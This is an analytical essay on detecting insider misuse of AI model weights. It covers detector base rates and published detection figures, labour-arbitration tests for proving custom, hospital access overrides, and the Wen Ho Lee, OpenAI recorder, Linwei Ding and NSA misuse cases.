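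*Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, by Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues, describes how an independent red team used fictional narratives to specify misuse, then added it to the records of real users. The researchers trying to detect it learned which activity was planted only after submitting their results. About 0.2% of users and 0.08% of user-days (one person's activity on one day) contained planted misuse, which is far closer to a realistic base rate than most tests are.

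In the main scenario, three insiders conspired to steal intellectual property and start a rival company. Senator and colleagues ran 484 experiments on two months of data. Their headline result was an area under the curve of 0.979, meaning a randomly chosen malicious day outranked a randomly chosen ordinary day about 98% of the time.

The detector that scored 0.979 still ranked many ordinary user-days above malicious ones, because ordinary days are far more common. It placed two malicious user-days in its top 50 and 37 of the month's 44 in its top 5,000. An analyst would have had to review all 5,000 user-days to find those 37.

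A detector designed to find the leader of such a conspiracy scored only 0.806 on the previous month's data. It gave no useful score to many of the malicious days, but nine of the 50 days it ranked highest were malicious, so 18% of the first 50 cases an analyst opened would have been malicious. For an analyst with time for only 50 cases, it was the better tool despite its lower overall score.

In *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (2017), Goldberg, Young and colleagues extended the work to 16 months and 54 planted cases from 28 scenarios. The best detector changed from month to month and could not have been known in advance. A method that combined many detectors came within 5% of the best one on average, and its monthly scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.93.

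The most encouraging result comes from October 2012, when the red team planted two conspiracies of three people each. Among about 150,000 user-days, the best detector ranked the first malicious day from one conspiracy 17th and from the other 13th. An analyst working down the list would have reached a real lead after 12 innocent days and could then have looked for accomplices. However, the researchers identified the best detector only after learning which user-days were malicious.

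The study could not measure how often an alert on a real employee was correct. Goldberg and colleagues assumed that any activity the red team had not planted was innocent, which is reasonable for such rare misconduct but could be wrong in some cases. They acknowledged that they could not know the true false-alarm rate on the live data.

### The synthetic CERT dataset

Few researchers can get records like these, because companies are reluctant to release logs of their employees' behaviour. Most instead use the CERT Insider Threat Dataset from the CERT division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Glasser and Lindauer explain in *Bridging the Gap* (2013) how they generated this kind of data for the same DARPA programme.

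Their software simulated the workstation logs of a large organisation over 500 days. It first created a network of employees linked by department, support work and friendship, then gave them computers, files and printers. Each simulated employee had interests, fixed personality traits and a level of job satisfaction that could change. These hidden qualities affected the behaviour recorded in the logs, so an unhappy employee might start arriving late.

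The designers then added a few threat scenarios developed with counterintelligence experts. In one, layoffs shrink an employee's team, and the employee becomes angry, arrives less punctually and uploads company documents to Dropbox for personal gain. The log records the departures, the irregular hours and the uploads, and the dataset's answer key identifies the culprit.

Anyone can use synthetic data without invading someone's privacy, and different teams can compare their detectors on the same cases. It can also confirm that a detector finds the 0.1% of employees who use USB drives most. But Glasser and Lindauer warned that it can't show those employees are more likely to be malicious, because the data's designers decided how malicious and innocent people would behave.

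A likelihood ratio compares how often a detector flags misuse with how often it flags normal behaviour. Both are simulated in CERT data, so a ratio measured on that data describes the simulated company. A detector may also learn patterns that exist only in the simulation. Help Net Security's *Why a new AI tool could change how we test insider threat* (2025) reports that models trained on such datasets often fail on live networks, though it gives no failure rate. The tool it describes, Chimera, uses language models to simulate individual employees and produce more varied logs. These logs may look more natural, but the misuse in them is still invented.

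### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors that use language models have high reported scores on CERT data. *DMFI* (2025) fine-tuned language models on descriptions of employees' activity. It caught 92.9% of the malicious cases in release 4.2 of the dataset with a false-positive rate of 0.9%, and 95.3% of its alerts were correct.

That last figure, called precision, depends on the share of test cases that were malicious. By Bayes' rule, *DMFI*'s three figures imply that this share was about one in six. If it were one in 1,000, only about 9% of the cases the same detector flagged would be malicious.

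*Insight-LLM* (2025) reports a detection rate of 96.8%, a false-positive rate of 4.8% and a precision of 96.3% on the same release. These figures can all be correct only if more than half the test cases were malicious. The paper also reports an F1 score higher than both its precision and its detection rate. F1 is normally an average of those two, so either the paper defines it unusually or one of its figures is wrong.

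*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) classifies people rather than individual activities, which is closer to what an investigator needs. It detected 81.4% of the insiders, and 57.6% of the people it flagged were guilty. It cut false positives from about 80 a day under a simple rule-based system to about six. The test data, CERT release 4.2, is simulated, although the paper calls it a real enterprise dataset. It contains 1,000 employees, 70 of them insiders, so the results correspond to flagging 57 guilty people and 42 innocent ones. If only one of the 1,000 were an insider, a flagged person would have less than a 2% chance of being guilty at the same error rates.

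*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested general-purpose language models on data where misuse was much rarer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote system logs in which 1% of messages showed a threat, then both it and GPT-4o tried to find them. Sonnet 3.7 did better on nearly every measure, particularly in avoiding false alarms, which matter most when misuse is rare. Having written the logs may have given it an advantage. Both models are now several generations old, and newer ones may well do better.

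The table applies the same base rate to ELICIT and the three detectors tested on CERT data. The last two columns are calculated from the published or implied error rates.

| Detector | Test data | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an alert is right if 1 case in 1,000 is misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELICIT, by Maloof and Stephens | Real network, red-team cases | 84% | 1.5% | 56 | 5% |
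| *DMFI* | CERT 4.2 | 92.9% | 0.9% | 103 | 9% |
| *Insight-LLM* | CERT 4.2 | 96.8% | 4.8% | 20 | 2% |
| *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* | CERT 4.2 | 81.4% | 4.5% | 18 | 2% |

The rows can't be used to rank the systems, because a case is a person in one test and one day of a person's activity in another. They still show that a detection rate alone is little guide to whether a flagged access is misuse. *Insight-LLM* has the highest detection rate in the table, but its likelihood ratio is less than half of ELICIT's.

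Newer benchmarks have begun to measure false alarms. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) simulates a company in which fixed rules decide what happens and language models write only the text of messages. Of its 2,904 records, 96.4% are noise. Some models reached verdicts equally well but differed so much in their false-positive rates on ordinary activity that one would be usable in practice and another would not.

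Language models can also explain their alerts, but this helps a reviewer only if the explanations are dependable. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) tested their dependability using detectors trained on CERT data. Three of seven runs failed to replicate the result under test, and two of those three used the same model and cohort as a run that supported it, but a different random seed. A reviewer should therefore check the log before accepting a model's explanation of why someone looks suspicious.

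### Why an archive can review every read

Detectors exist because nobody can read a million records a day. Axelsson expected the base-rate problem to get worse, since faster computers would produce more records while intrusions grew more slowly. Freezing a model eases the problem by reducing the number of access records. In the hypothetical archive, one person can review all 40 of a year's reads in 20 hours.

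A detector with the error rates of the 1,000-person example would save most of those 20 hours, but it would miss one misuse in ten. Reviewing every read is better when the loss could be permanent. At 4,000 reads a year, however, full review would take 2,000 hours, about one person's full-time job, and the archive's staff would need a way to choose which reads to review. A developer that lets researchers query old models freely could reach 4,000 reads quickly.

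When a reviewer examines every read, selection for review is not evidence of misuse. Legitimate reads and misuse are equally likely to be selected, so the likelihood ratio is 1. This also benefits custodians, because a reviewer can ask about a read without implying suspicion. The reviewer still has to decide whether the custodian's explanation is true, which is the hard part.

Suppose that one read in 1,000 is misuse, which for this archive means one case every 25 years on average. Suppose also that the reviewer cannot confirm a work purpose for 90% of misuses and 5% of legitimate reads, perhaps because someone forgot a ticket or a project lead has left. An unconfirmed purpose then has a likelihood ratio of 18, but by Bayes' rule the chance of misuse is still under 2%. On average, the reviewer would be unable to confirm a purpose for two innocent custodians a year.

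Better records would improve these odds more than a better monitor could. If stricter ticketing cut the 5% to 0.5%, an innocent custodian would have an unconfirmed read only once in five years, and such a read would have a 15% chance of being misuse, which is high enough to be worth investigating.

The reviewer can also err by believing a false explanation. If half of all misusers and nearly all innocent custodians could give a plausible explanation, hearing one would only halve the odds of misuse. Confirming the explanation through records or a colleague with no stake in the read lowers the odds much further. Under the assumptions above, the reviewer would confirm a purpose for 95% of legitimate reads and 10% of misuses, so confirmation reduces the odds more than ninefold. Half an hour is enough to check that a study exists, that it needed this model and that the data went to the destination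 listed on the ticket.

Reviewing every read does not cover deletions, permission changes or key use, each of which needs its own log and reviewer. Axelsson's argument still applies in full to the ordinary company systems where custodians do most of their other work.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Developers could resolve much of this disagreement by publishing a few counts each year: how many times their archives were read, how many reads a monitor flagged, how many of those lacked a confirmed purpose, and how many proved to be misuse. A thief could not learn how the monitor works from these counts. Critics could use them to check how many innocent people the monitor flags for each real case of misuse, and whether supporters are right that the number is small.

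Confirmed cases alone would not establish the base rate of misuse. If an archive with 40 reads a year found no misuse in ten years, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one read in 130. Pooling the records of five such archives would lower that limit to about one in 670. The count would include only misuse that somebody noticed, so a zero could mean either that the custodians were honest or that the reviewer missed something.

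Red-team exercises on real weight stores can distinguish between those two possibilities. With senior managers' approval, a trusted custodian would read a harmless file stored in place of the weights, with no legitimate purpose, and the developer would record whether the reviewer noticed and how long it took. Regular exercises would also keep archive reviewers alert, since they might see one real case in a career.

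If reviewers caught all five reads planted in exercises, their true detection rate could still be as low as 55%. Catching all of 20 would put it above 86% with 95% confidence, provided that the exercises were independent and as hard to detect as real misuse. To calculate a likelihood ratio, the developer also needs to count the legitimate reads that reviewers wrongly questioned over the same period.

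## Whether customary handling can stand in for a missing rule

Counting the reads that reviewers wrongly question requires knowing which reads are legitimate, and written policy doesn't always settle that. Suppose a researcher in the hypothetical archive has standing permission to restore retired models. At eleven one night she loads one, talks to it for an hour through a text interface, and shuts it down without copying anything. The developer's policy forbids copying weights or sending them outside the company, but it doesn't mention conversation, and the developer doesn't require a ticket for every read.

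If a custodian has broken no written rule, a reviewer who thinks she did something wrong needs another standard. The most likely one is customary handling, or how custodians treat the weights in practice. If her colleagues restore old models only for studies, the reviewer may argue that she should have known to do the same.

Other gaps of this kind are easy to find in an archive.

| Act that no rule covers | A good-faith reason for it | Customary handling to check |
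|---|---|---|
| Talking to a retired model at night | The machines are free | Whether colleagues restore models without a study |
| Privately evaluating a shelved model | Trying an idea before proposing a study | Whether colleagues run trial tests before they request approval |
| Keeping a convenience copy on a faster server | The main store is slow | Who else kept copies, who knew, and how long the copies lasted |
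| Keeping access after a change of role | Helping a successor | Whether managers usually ask former custodians for help |

A custodian may keep access after changing roles without doing anything, because an administrator forgot to withdraw the permission. If that happens often, leaving permissions in place is the administrators' custom and is not evidence about the custodian.

### How to prove a custom

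Labour arbitrators have a well-developed method for proving customs, because unions and employers often argue over habits that no contract mentions. According to the Montana Department of Labor and Industry's *The Two Sources of Past Practice*, arbitrators still quote Richard Mittenthal's 1961 paper, *Past Practice and the Administration of Collective Bargaining Agreements*, more often than his 1994 re-evaluation.

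Mittenthal found that the side relying on a past practice often could not prove it. Union witnesses and supervisors each remember the occasions that suit their own side. Another arbitrator, Harry Shulman, called the result a "bog of contradictions, fragments, doubts, and one-sided views". Mittenthal thought written records were the best solution, but factories seldom kept them for long. Past practice should be easier to prove in an archive of weights, which already logs every read and can keep approval tickets for years at little cost.

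A reviewer should define the custom before examining the read in question. "Restores without a ticket", "restores after ten at night" and "restores for conversation" are different categories, and a reviewer who chooses among them afterwards can usually find one that only the researcher fits. The reviewer should then collect every earlier read in the category, including those that contradict the supposed custom, and match them with tickets. Colleagues should separately describe how they handle the same situation before hearing what the researcher did.

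Suppose the archive's log for the past three years contains 120 reads, 30 of which restored a retired model. Of those 30 restores, 24 have a ticket for a named study. Senior researchers made four of the other six, either to show a model to visitors or to settle a question about how it used to answer. Nobody can explain the last two. Only one of the 30 restores happened after ten at night, and it had a ticket. Three colleagues say anyone may try an old model when the machines are free, while two say they would always ask first.

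### The tests for a binding practice

According to Mittenthal, conduct becomes a practice if it is clear and consistent, if people have repeated it for long enough, and if employees and supervisors both know of it and accept it. Western Washington University's *Past Practice* gives its staff much the same test.

The habit of opening a ticket is fairly clear but not consistent, since staff skipped the ticket in six of 30 restores. Mittenthal rules out practices that people have broken as often as they have followed, and he is confident only about practices that never vary. Six departures in 30 are too many to dismiss easily as lapses. They suggest that staff consider a ticket normal for a study but optional for a quick look.

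There is enough repetition for studies but almost none for late-night use. Mittenthal gives no formula for how many instances a practice needs, but he says one or two are too few, so a single restore after ten at night cannot show how the archive's staff treat such restores.

Management's acceptance of the practice would favour the researcher. In its guidance on past practice, the U.S. Coast Guard looks for management's knowledge of the practice and its express or implied consent. If the head of the archive saw the six restores without tickets in a monthly summary and never objected, that silence implies consent. If nobody received the summaries, the restores are evidence of what the staff did, but not of management's consent.

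Mittenthal also limits a practice to the circumstances that produced it, so a way of assigning work that arose from the night shift's needs doesn't automatically apply by day. The archive's tickets could have a similarly narrow origin. If staff began using them to share scarce processors during working hours, the custom has little to do with an idle machine at eleven at night. But it applies at any hour if the tickets began after an argument over who had opened a sensitive model.

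He also distinguishes a practice from its results. In his example, a factory always gives overtime to the crew already working on a job, and over the years two crews happen to receive about equal amounts. Equal overtime is a side effect, and neither crew can claim it as a practice. An archive with no night-time conversations in its log may likewise have no custom against them, because its staff may go home at six.

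The records therefore don't establish a custom that the researcher broke. They would help her case more than the developer's, partly because arbitrators mostly use past practice to protect something employees already have. Mittenthal lists rulings that preserved paid lunch periods, washing time and free milk. He also imagines a factory that has always overlooked lateness of under five minutes and then, without warning, disciplines a few workers for it, and he doubts that it would have just cause. A developer that had tolerated six quick looks at old models and then punished the seventh would be in the same position.

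Custom can also conflict with a written rule. Suppose the policy said "approved research only", but senior staff had used retired models to entertain visitors for years. Many arbitrators would apply the policy's plain words. Mittenthal would let the practice prevail only if strong evidence showed that both sides had in effect agreed to change the rule. A few unpunished demonstrations should fall well short of proving such an agreement for a safety rule.

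A developer can use the tests to check its own reasoning even where no arbitrator could enforce them, because they require it to produce past cases before claiming that "everyone knows" something.

### Objections to relying on custom

A custom may be careless. Judge Learned Hand made the best-known legal statement of this objection in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing barges of coal from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow off New Jersey. The weather bureau at Arlington had broadcast a warning the evening before the gale, but neither tug had a working radio receiver. Four other tows had already sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of an earlier forecast. In the tug owner's defence, the trade had not generally adopted receivers, and only one company supplied them to its tugs.

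Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. He went further than the case needed, since he also found that there was no custom about receivers, which only some tugs had.

If every storage administrator in an archive uses one shared account, each of them is following custom, but the archive is still badly run. The developer is responsible for fixing this and can forbid shared accounts immediately. Hand was deciding whether shipowners should pay for a loss, and his reasoning does not justify an employer in punishing a worker who followed the employer's own careless habits. It does protect a custodian who is more careful than custom requires, for example by insisting on a separate login.

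Another weakness is the small number of events. Suppose staff have restored a held-back model ten times, each time with a ticket. Even if they tended to skip the ticket one time in five, there would be about an 11% chance that all ten restores had one. And if two researchers made all ten restores, the record shows only those two people's habits. More years of logs would help, as would colleagues' accounts of what they would have done. Without either, the reviewer should conclude that no custom exists yet.

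People tend not to notice when senior staff depart from custom, which makes the custom look stricter than it is. In the example, a reviewer who treats the four demonstrations and quick checks as obviously fine would leave them out and count only the junior staff's restores. Mittenthal thinks some differences in treatment are fair. He thinks an arbitrator should ask why the cases came out differently, so he would let a factory dismiss a new employee for starting a fight even if it had only suspended veterans for fighting. A senior researcher who shows a model to visitors on the director's instructions has a reason that others lack. But if the researcher does it only because nobody dares to object, the reviewer should count that restore as evidence of what the archive allows.

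Logs also leave out spoken permission. If a project lead says "go ahead, try the old one" in a corridor, the reviewer has to ask the lead before treating a missing ticket as a departure from usual practice. The lead must also have had the authority to say yes. *Past practices and the administration of collective bargaining agreements* (Mittenthal, Elson and Hogan, 1961) summarises a related point that Alex Elson raised in the discussion of Mittenthal's paper, that the people who negotiate a contract are not the people who adopt practices on the shop floor. Likewise, custodians who tolerate each other's experiments may have no power to permit them. A developer can avoid most of these arguments by having whoever gives spoken permission confirm it in writing the next day.

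### Hospitals where exceptions became routine

*Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, a doctoral thesis by Lillian Rostad, explains that hospitals that restrict who may open a patient's record often let staff override the restriction, because clinicians need a way around it in an emergency. Each role has a set of permissions, and the override covers cases that the permissions don't. The hospital logs each override so that someone can check it later.

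The override is a useful indicator only while it stays rare. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital's electronic patient records and found that staff used the override too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. Checking every override at a large hospital is unworkable, and checking even a few per cent takes a lot of labour.

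An override becomes weaker evidence of misuse as people use it more for ordinary access. Suppose that one access in 1,000 is misuse and that every misuse goes through the override. If 1% of ordinary accesses also use the override, the likelihood ratio is 100, and an override has about a 9% chance of being misuse. If half of ordinary accesses use it, the ratio falls to 2 and the chance to 0.2%. Misuse is just as serious in both cases, but a reviewer learns almost nothing from an override in the second.

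The same can happen in an archive that has an emergency route around its ticket system. If 20 of the 40 yearly reads go through the emergency route, perhaps because the approver is often on leave, a custodian who uses it is behaving normally. The developer should fix the ticket system before drawing any conclusion from who avoids it, and adding a second approver might be enough to fix it.

Norway's code of conduct for the health sector offers another remedy. *Fact sheet 14* describes decision-based access, which requires a decision to treat the patient before anyone may open the record. Access depends on the clinician's involvement with that patient, whatever their position in the hospital. The equivalent for weights is to tie access to an approved study and let it expire when the study ends. This also closes the gap left by custodians who change roles, and it gives the reviewer a recorded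 decision to check, so the argument about custom seldom arises.

### The Wen Ho Lee case

The case of Wen Ho Lee shows how much can depend on a comparison with colleagues' practice. Lee worked in X Division, the nuclear weapons design division of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US. In 1993 and 1994 he moved weapons files from the laboratory's secure network to its open one and copied them onto portable tapes. In 1997 he made another tape directly from the secure network, after a policy change let users attach tape drives to it. The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) put the total at more than 800 megabytes, the equivalent of over 400,000 pages. The files included the programs that simulate nuclear weapons and data on the weapons' exact dimensions. Investigators never accounted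 for seven of the tapes.

The files' classification was disputed from the start. When Lee copied them, they were labeled "protect as restricted data", or PARD, which the weapons laboratories used for scientific data that was too plentiful and changed too often to classify item by item. Broad (2000), in *Files in Question in Los Alamos Case Were Reclassified*, reported that the government assigned higher classifications only after the laboratory had fired Lee in March 1999. The indictment nevertheless described the files as secret or confidential. Energy Department officials replied that everything on the secure network was considered secret and that PARD was a convenience. Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI director Louis Freeh also insisted that all the information was secret or confidential (Reno and Freeh (2000), in *Statement for the Record*).

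The loose label left room to argue about how carefully a scientist had to store the files, but it is much harder to read as permission to put them on a network reachable from anywhere in the world.

X Division scientists customarily took unclassified work to the secure network for its greater computing power and then brought it back. A monitor that only counted transfers would have shown Lee doing what his colleagues did. According to Reno and Freeh, Lee's transfers differed in content and method. He typed a command that marked classified files as unclassified, and he spent nearly 40 hours on the downloads over 70 days. His colleagues were ready to testify that nobody had a work reason to assemble the files that way or put them on tape, and that he had little involvement with much of the data.

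Lee's lawyers said the data related "directly" to his work, the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported in June. Lee later explained that he wanted backups in case the system changed or crashed, which would make the tapes an extreme form of convenience copy. A reviewer in American Scientist found this unconvincing because Lee did not explain why he couldn't have kept backups within the secure system. No jury weighed the colleagues' testimony against his account. Reno and Freeh gave no count of how other scientists handled PARD files, which is the evidence needed first under Mittenthal's tests.

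The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Sends Experts on Chinese Spying to Los Alamos Lab* (1999) reported that Lee's downloads came in a few large bursts, which led officials to think he might have been meeting specific requests from Chinese military intelligence. Ordinary project work also produces bursts. The FBI found no direct evidence that he gave classified information to any foreign government, and prosecutors never charged him with espionage.

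Even the colleagues' accounts became unreliable when investigators relayed them. At a bail hearing in December 1999, the FBI's lead agent testified that Lee had lied to a colleague, Kuok-Mee Ling, by asking to use his computer to download a résumé. In August 2000 the agent conceded that Ling had repeatedly told the FBI that Lee asked to download data files, the Los Angeles Times reported. The judge had relied on the false version when he refused bail. A reviewer of an archive can easily guard against this by having each colleague write or sign their own account.

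The government charged Lee with 59 counts and held him in solitary confinement for nine months before trial. On 13 September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defence information, and the judge, James Parker, sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served. Parker said that the executive branch had led him astray, and he apologised to Lee from the bench. Reno and Freeh said they accepted the plea chiefly to learn what had happened to the tapes, but also because of a ruling that would have exposed weapons secrets at a trial. The Senate subcommittee found that Lee had acted without proper authority and repeatedly lied, and that the investigation was inept. It rejected his supporters' claim that the government had singled him out because of his ethnicity.

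The strongest evidence against Lee did not depend on customary handling. He removed classification markings from documents, tried 18 times to enter his old section after losing access, and began deleting the files three days after an FBI interview. Those acts suggest he knew the files did not belong where he had put them, but they do not show why he took them.

The files stayed on the open network until January 1999, but the laboratory could also have found them years earlier by asking about the transfers. The Attorney General's Review Team's *Final Report* (2000) established that logs of the transfers existed in 1994 and that other scientists would have recognised the file names as classified, but nobody showed them the list. *NADIR* describes software that Los Alamos had designed to compare each user's weekly activity with rules for normal and suspicious behaviour. X Division's users had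 signed forms that restricted the secure network to official business and allowed audits of their files, so asking Lee about the transfers would have surprised nobody.

### What custom can justify

The archive's customary practice is enough reason for a reviewer to ask the researcher who talked to a retired model what the restore was for. She may have had spoken permission or been following a practice that the log didn't record. If she had instead run private evaluations of a shelved model, the reviewer should ask sooner, because a mistake could do more harm.

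The developer can also turn the custom into a rule. It might let custodians talk to retired models if they record a purpose first, and forbid them to restore a held-back model without approval. Mittenthal's factory, which had tolerated lateness, could discipline latecomers once it had told them that it would no longer do so. Similarly, a developer can enforce its new rule from the day it announces it, but can't apply it to what happened on the night that prompted it.

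Custom alone cannot support a finding that a researcher misused the weights. At most, it can occasionally replace a written warning. Suppose that for five years every custodian, regardless of rank, has asked the head of the archive before restoring a held-back model, and that the researcher has sent a dozen such requests herself. If she then restores such a model without asking, her earlier requests prove that she knew the custom, but not that she meant any harm by ignoring it.

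## What unusual personal interest shows

An access log can prove that a custodian opened a held-back model without asking, but not why. To find out why, reviewers usually search her wider behaviour for signs that she cares about the model more than her job requires. Unusual personal interest here means attention to an asset beyond what the person's role explains.

A custodian might search repeatedly for documents about one model, ask colleagues who holds the decryption keys, or run a private project on old checkpoints. Some people grow attached to a particular retired model and keep finding reasons to restore it. Outside ties, such as a stake in a start-up or a job offer from a foreign government's AI company, also count as personal interest if they make the weights more valuable to the custodian.

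All of these have ordinary explanations. Someone who asks who holds the keys may be arranging holiday cover, or may think too many people hold them. Researchers tend to join AI developers because models interest them, and a company that keeps a retired model available, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 3, evidently expects people to go on caring about it. A reviewer also has to know what the role involves beyond the job description, which rarely mentions the background reading a good engineer does.

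### The recorder at OpenAI

Personal interest became evidence in the case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom federal agents arrested on 9 October 2026. The case concerns recorded conversations rather than model weights, but it is recent and unusually well documented. Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and US permanent resident, had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025. Prosecutors allege that he hid a small audio recorder behind a television in a San Francisco conference room that executives used for leadership meetings and government briefings.

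The complaint describes questions the engineer asked one of OpenAI's internal tools about six weeks before the recorder was hidden. He asked which rooms held six or more people and where the company usually met external partners, according to *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026). The Justice Department's announcement, as summarised in *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (Hindustan Times, 2026), adds that he asked about building addresses, room calendars and where executives sat. He had no authority to enter the room in question.

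In an October memorandum arguing that he should stay in jail, prosecutors also cited internal searches about OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials and messages in which a member of the Saudi royal family urged him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, CBS News reports in *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. According to prosecutors, he agreed but said he would wait until his shares vested.

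Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the engineer repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about meetings with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, and with the Saudi communications ministry. He allegedly looked up a visit by ministry officials on 9 September and later asked for internal context about the visit, including Slack messages.

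On 23 November prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. According to the filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), dozens were recorded at OpenAI throughout September, and many of those included discussion of "what may be trade secrets". Investigators also found a photograph of a confidential term sheet for a partnership. Prosecutors date the placement of the hidden recorder to about 28 September, so any recordings from earlier in the month must have come from another device or an earlier placement.

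IT Home's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段* reports that Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to the single charge against him, intercepting oral communications. He denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyers say he has no special or covert ties to its government. They say he acted as an "overly curious tinkerer" with no worse intentions, so the defence offers his unusual interest as the innocent explanation for his conduct.

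The charge has stayed narrow. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that prosecutors said in mid-November they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, stolen trade secrets or work for a foreign government. At a hearing on 24 November, a prosecutor said that there were 540 recordings and that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. Judge Alex Tse nevertheless ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." His lawyer confirmed the release to The National (*Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026). The court has set the trial for 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

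OpenAI said in October, before prosecutors disclosed the recordings, that it had seen no sign of improper access to model weights (ABC News, *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug*, 2026). Meeting recordings could reveal plans and technical ideas but cannot contain a model's weights.

### Finding the act and finding the person

A routine physical check found the recorder on 30 September. OpenAI then used its own AI models to trace the device to an employee, and a camera installed afterwards filmed Alfozan looking behind the television on 5 October. His questions about rooms had been in the company's records for weeks. Gioino asked OpenAI whether those questions had triggered an alert before the recorder was found, but the company had not replied when the article appeared. On the public record, his interest helped OpenAI identify him only after the recorder had been found.

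Attribution is much easier because it starts from a known act. Suppose the developer in the invented archive finds an unauthorised copy of a model and knows that one of its 20 custodians made it. Before anyone examines their behaviour, each has a 5% chance of being responsible. If unusual interest is three times as common among misusers as among honest staff, finding it in one custodian raises that person's chance to about 14%. If there were no sign of an unauthorised copy, the same finding would leave the chance of misuse far below 1%.

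Even if the interested custodian has a 14% chance of being the culprit, the culprit is far more likely to be among the other 19. A reviewer who stops at the first interested person will usually have the wrong one. Alfozan's case includes more specific evidence, such as the camera footage and recordings on his own computer.

His background would also have made the searches hard to interpret in advance. He was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, according to Antena 3, and he hosted a round table that the Saudi communications minister attended. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) notes that he was a venture partner at a Riyadh investment firm. In a podcast he had talked about returning home one day and about a group of Saudi professionals in the Bay Area who would advise companies there. A person with those connections might well ask about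 a Saudi delegation's visit, and a monitor that flagged the question could be flagging only his nationality. The questions about where executives met are less ambiguous, though an assistant arranging a meeting would ask them too.

Linwei Ding's outside ties also came to light late. A jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of taking AI trade secrets. The US Justice Department's *Former Google engineer found guilty* states that he took more than 2,000 pages between about May 2022 and April 2023. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he was founding his own company.

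Google noticed some uploads in December 2023 and sent an internal investigator to question him. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, which describes the original indictment, he said he had saved the files as evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving. He resigned soon afterwards. Google learned only then that he had presented his own company at an investor conference in China, so again the access came to light first.

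His answer would have been much harder to believe if the developer had known about the start-ups. It could have learned about them by requiring all staff to declare outside jobs and companies, without watching anyone's searches or messages. Staff would break such a rule by concealing a role, but not just by reading a great deal about data centres.

### Insiders who stole their own work

Researchers have studied groups of thieves to learn how common personal interest is among them, which single cases cannot show. Andrew Moore, Dawn Cappelli and colleagues at CERT, the Carnegie Mellon group behind the synthetic dataset, examined 48 cases of stolen intellectual property in *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (2011) and found two main patterns. An "entitled independent" acts mostly alone and takes information to a new job or a side business, often believing it belongs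 to them because they helped create it. An "ambitious leader" recruits others to steal for a larger purpose, such as founding a rival company or helping a foreign organisation.

The first pattern is hard to detect by monitoring interest. An engineer who steals the product she built has paid attention to it for years, but her role explains all of that attention, so a reviewer looking for interest beyond the role would overlook her. The equivalent in an archive is the researcher who trained a retired model. She knows it better than anyone and has the best reason to restore it, but she may also be the most likely to think of it as hers.

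CERT's work suggests that timing is more useful than personal interest. Many of the thieves took at least some of the material within 30 days of leaving, and CERT researchers later recommended reviewing departing employees' data transfers over that period. Resignations are recorded, so the developer can review everyone who leaves in the same way without guessing how they feel about a model, though most of them will be innocent.

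All 48 cases involve known thieves, so they can suggest how often thieves have a sense of ownership, but not how often honest engineers do. A likelihood ratio requires both rates. Pride in one's own work is presumably very common among people who never steal.

### Partners, celebrities and relatives

Intelligence staff have misused their access for more intimate reasons. In September 2013 George Ellard, inspector general of the US National Security Agency (NSA), answered Senator Chuck Grassley's inquiry about deliberate misuse of the agency's surveillance systems. His letter listed 12 substantiated cases since the start of 2003, several involving partners or former partners.

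On his first day with access, one military analyst searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend. He said he had wanted to practise on the system. An audit found the searches four days later. Another employee suspected her husband of being unfaithful and collected calls from a foreign number she had found in his phone. She later reported this herself. A third listened to the calls of several foreign women and was discovered because one of them suspected it and told another government employee.

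Personal interest was the motive in these cases, but nobody had used it as an early warning. The NSA's logs could record which number an analyst searched for, but the agency could not tell from the number alone that it belonged to his girlfriend. Knowing that in advance would have required a record of its staff's romantic partners. The audit of the first analyst did not need such a record because it checked whether his searches had a valid intelligence purpose.

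Twelve known cases in about a decade is also very few for an agency with tens of thousands of staff. The true number is probably higher, since several cases surfaced only through confessions or chance. Nobody knows how many employees had a jealous interest in someone but never misused the system, so the letter can't be used to estimate a likelihood ratio either.

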